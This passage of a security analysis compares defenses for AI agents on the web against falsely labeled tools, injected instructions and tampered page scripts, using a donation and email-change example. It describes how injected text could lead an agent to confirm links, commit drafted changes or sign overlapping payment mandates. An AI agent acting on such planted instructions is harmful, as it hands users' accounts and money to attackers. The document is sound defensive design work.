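ConLeash assumes that tool descriptions are truthful. Its threat model excludes malicious MCP servers, and the language model infers a call's effects from the tool's specification and the arguments. A falsely labeled `donate` tool would therefore get the same boundary as an accurately labeled one, and a lasting approval would let it run without a prompt. Even when labels are accurate, ConLeash classes both a donation and an email change as "writes". Its rules also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today". ConLeash is useful against an agent that goes beyond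 its task, but a falsely labeled tool requires a check by somebody who can observe or control the tool's effect.

### Confirmation by the service that makes the change

For an email change at an honest shelter, that party is the shelter's server. It receives the actual request, including the attacker's address, so it can ask the donor about the real effect regardless of the tool's label.

The server can start by requiring re-authentication with a password, a one-time code or a passkey before it accepts the new address. A passkey is a signing key on the user's device that works only for the site that registered it. Any of these stops an attacker who has only the donor's session. They also stop a giving service with an overly broad token, provided the shelter requires re-authentication for requests made with tokens.

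The tampered script can get around this by asking for the password while the donor thinks they are paying. A passkey is harder to steal, but the script runs on the shelter's genuine page, so it could start a real passkey check for the email change and present it as part of the donation. The shelter could prevent this by handling account changes at a separate web address that loads no outside scripts, and by making the passkey valid only there.

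A notice helps when re-authentication fails, but it has to go to the old address because the attacker reads the new one. It doesn't prevent anything, but it contradicts the tool's thank-you message and lets the donor learn what happened while they may still have time to act.

Requiring confirmation from the old address is stricter. The server keeps the current address until the donor opens a link in a message such as "Change the email address on your shelter account to this new one?" This message works as a second consent prompt, written by the server that makes the change. An attacker with the donor's session and password would still need access to the donor's mailbox. But many people change their address because they have lost access to the old one. They need another route, perhaps through the shelter's support staff, and an attacker can try that route too. If the donor's agent can read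 the mailbox, planted text might also lead it to open the link, so the client should let only the user open such links.

Another option is to delay the change and send password resets only to the old address in the meantime. In the donation example, the attacker waited some days before clicking "Forgot password". If the change were still pending, the reset link would go to the donor. Suppose a donor has an even chance of seeing the notice on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance of missing it throughout a three-day delay is

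*(1 − ½)³ = 1/8*

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a delay makes a notice more useful. But the delay also makes every honest user wait.

Finally, the shelter can let the donor reverse the address change for some weeks afterward. When the donor does, the server should restore the old address, end all sessions, cancel pending resets and require a new password, because the attacker may still be signed in. The reversal link should expire, because someone else, such as a former employer, might later control the old mailbox.

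These steps protect donors against the tampered script, the giving service, and anyone who alters an installed tool that acts through the shelter's server. They aren't needed against an advertiser's frame, which can't change the email address.

None of these measures helps if the shelter itself is dishonest. The same server prompts for the password, sends the notice, enforces the delay and writes to the database, so the people who run it can change the database without the other steps. They could also show the donor the old address on the account page while using a different one internally. Only limits outside the shelter, such as the bank's cap on the payment, would still hold.

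### Payment mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Payments are easier to protect from a dishonest site because other companies take part in them. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed records of what a buyer has authorized. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

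A mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a later purchase, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase. A donation would work roughly like this:

1. The donor approves an open payment mandate on a trusted surface, with a limit of $5 and the shelter as payee. The mandate carries the donor's signature and names the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use it.
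2. The shelter prepares a checkout and signs it.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for the checkout and the payment. Each contains a fingerprint of the open mandate it belongs to, and the payment mandate also refers to that particular checkout.
4. The shelter's payment processor and the credential provider, which holds the donor's payment details, verify the donor's signature. The amount and payee also have to comply with the donor's limits.
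5. The credential provider releases a payment token to the shelter only after it has received and verified the final payment mandate.

This goes further than the dynamic linking in EU payment rules, because it also ties the payment to what the buyer is getting. An attacker who steals a mandate for the $5 gift can't attach it to a different checkout. An agent that asks for $50 exceeds the limit, and a payment to the attacker's account has the wrong payee. In a dispute, the companies involved can match the checkout and payment records by their shared fingerprint.

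The main gap is that an agent could approve several valid checkouts under the same open mandate. A donor who authorized $5 might then pay $20 for four gifts if nobody noticed the overlap. The part of the agent that contains the model is not supposed to sign overlapping mandates unless it has a receipt showing that the earlier one failed, but AP2 treats that model as a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the protocol doesn't require them to. The claim that the limits strictly bound the worst-case loss therefore depends on an optional check.

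The mandates also don't prevent a bad purchase within the limits. The shelter's signature proves that the offer came from the shelter, but it doesn't prove that the shelter will spend the money as promised. Like dynamic linking, AP2 can't stop the email change, because the false tool never requests a payment.

### Drafting a change before committing it

Kale suggests splitting high-impact actions into two calls. An agent can draft an email change, but a separate tool has to commit it. The commit tool checks the session and whether the draft is recent, and may also ask a person to approve.

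The approval matters more than Kale suggests by calling it optional. If the commit tool checks only that the draft is a minute old, an agent following an injected instruction can call the draft tool and then the commit tool. A person who sees "Pending change: replace your email address with this one" can stop the change. If an honest server stores the draft, the prompt can show the server's record of the pending action instead of the tool's label. A donation draft could likewise show the amount, frequency and recipient, such as "$5, once, to the shelter", so that a monthly charge would be visible.

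The tampered script could bypass the draft by sending the request that the account settings page normally sends. To prevent this, the shelter would have to remove that one-step route for everyone, including people who change their address by hand.

SC Media also describes a "signed intent digest". When the user makes a request, software outside the model creates and signs a record containing a fingerprint of the request and the operation it requires. The tool then checks that the signed operation matches the one it is about to perform. This can stop a misled agent from using a legitimate tool for a different operation, but a malicious tool can ignore the check. In the donation attack, the shelter's server would have to check the digest and refuse an email change that arrived with a digest for a donation.

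### Restricting the sites an agent may use

Chrome for Developers advises agent developers to limit an agent to the web origins relevant to the user's task. For a donation, these might be the sites of the shelter and its payment company. An injected instruction then couldn't send the agent to an unrelated site with the donor's details, and the agent wouldn't call a false checkout tool in an advertiser's frame.

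The restriction applies only to the agent, so a script on the shelter's page can still contact the attacker's server unless the shelter's own security policy blocks such requests. The email change doesn't need an outside server, because the script sends it to the shelter's own server.

Somebody also has to draw up the list of sites. If the agent's model chooses them, text on a page might cause it to add one. If the user has to approve each site, they may not know whether an unfamiliar payment company belongs on the list.

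### Questions that a tool asks while it runs

When a WebMCP tool consults the user through `requestUserInteraction`, the page draws the dialog, so a tool with a false label can also show the user a false question. According to the WebML Community Group, a tool can make such a request several times in one call, so a page could also repeat its question until the user agrees. According to W3C's minutes of the May meeting, Benjamin VanderSloot wanted a guarantee that the user would always see an interaction that a tool requests. That would be useful, but the page could still put false text in the dialog.

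In June, Brandon Walderman proposed a three-mode replacement on GitHub in *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026).

| Mode | Who draws the question | How a dishonest page could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive | The page | Writes a false question in its own dialog |
| Form | The agent's software, from the page's list of fields | Gets its questions into an interface that the user trusts |
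| URL | Another web page that the user opens | Sends the user to an imitation of a sign-in page |

The second and third columns are partly inferred, because the proposal left the detailed steps for later. The risk in the form mode is close to one Dominic Farolino touched on at the 11 June meeting, when he said he would trust the agent's interface if a tool asked him to type information into a form. Walderman pointed out that the agent's software could also see the answers, even if its model could not. He thought the URL mode was better for sensitive information, because the answers don't pass through the agent.

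According to W3C's minutes, the group resolved that day to specify the interactive mode first and keep discussing the other two. Farolino had become more skeptical of the form mode, and objected that a tool can already send the user to another site without a special function. This order is reasonable for ordinary browsing, since a page can already show dialogs, but it starts with the mode that is least useful against false labels. The URL mode could take the donor to the shelter's separate account page, away from both the agent and the supplier's script, but only if the browser made the address clear and the tool's author chose to use the mode, which a tampered script wouldn't do.

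Farolino also objected to filling the specification with unfinished interfaces. When another contributor suggested removing the old interface until the group had a replacement, he agreed and posted a change to do so. Google's guidance for tool authors (Chrome for Developers, 2026), last updated on 1 September, still describes `requestUserInteraction` as part of the draft and suggests a confirmation dialog for sensitive actions such as purchases. W3C's minutes of 20 August record no further decision on the three modes.

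On 28 May the group had also resolved that a tool counts as not consequential unless its author uses the hint that marks important actions. According to W3C's minutes, an estimate from an earlier discussion was that perhaps 90% of tools are neither destructive nor consequential, and Johann Hofmann wanted to avoid tiring users with prompts. He also noted that developers may forget to label their tools. If an author forgets the label or dishonestly omits it, the hint gives the browser no reason to ask the user. Victor Huang described the label as more of a hint than a fixed contract. To protect donors, a browser therefore has to treat a missing hint as no information, not as a sign that the tool is safe.

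### The measures compared

The second column of this table assumes that the party in the last column is honest and does its part.

| Measure | Attacker stopped | Burden on the user | Party to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment credential with a fixed payee, amount and expiry | Anyone who redirects, raises or repeats the charge | Low, if the client fills in the limits | The bank |
| ConLeash's boundaries | None that lies about its tool; catches an agent that exceeds earlier approvals | A prompt when a call crosses a boundary | ConLeash and the tool's author |
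| Re-authentication for email changes | A script or token holder without the password or passkey | A password, code or passkey at each change | The service |
| Notice to the old address, with delay and reversal | A script or token holder, if the donor reads the notice in time | A wait of some days | The service and the mailbox provider |
| Confirmation from the old address | A script or token holder, even with the password | One message to answer; trouble if the mailbox is lost | The service and the mailbox provider |
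| AP2 mandates | An agent or outsider who changes the payee, exceeds the amount or swaps the checkout | Approving the limits in advance | The trusted surface and the payment companies |
| Draft, then commit | A script or token holder, if no one-step route remains and a person approves the draft | A second approval | The service |
| Limits on sites | A frame or site outside the task | Possible questions about unfamiliar sites | The client and whoever draws up the list |
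| Dialog drawn by the page | None | An extra dialog | The page |
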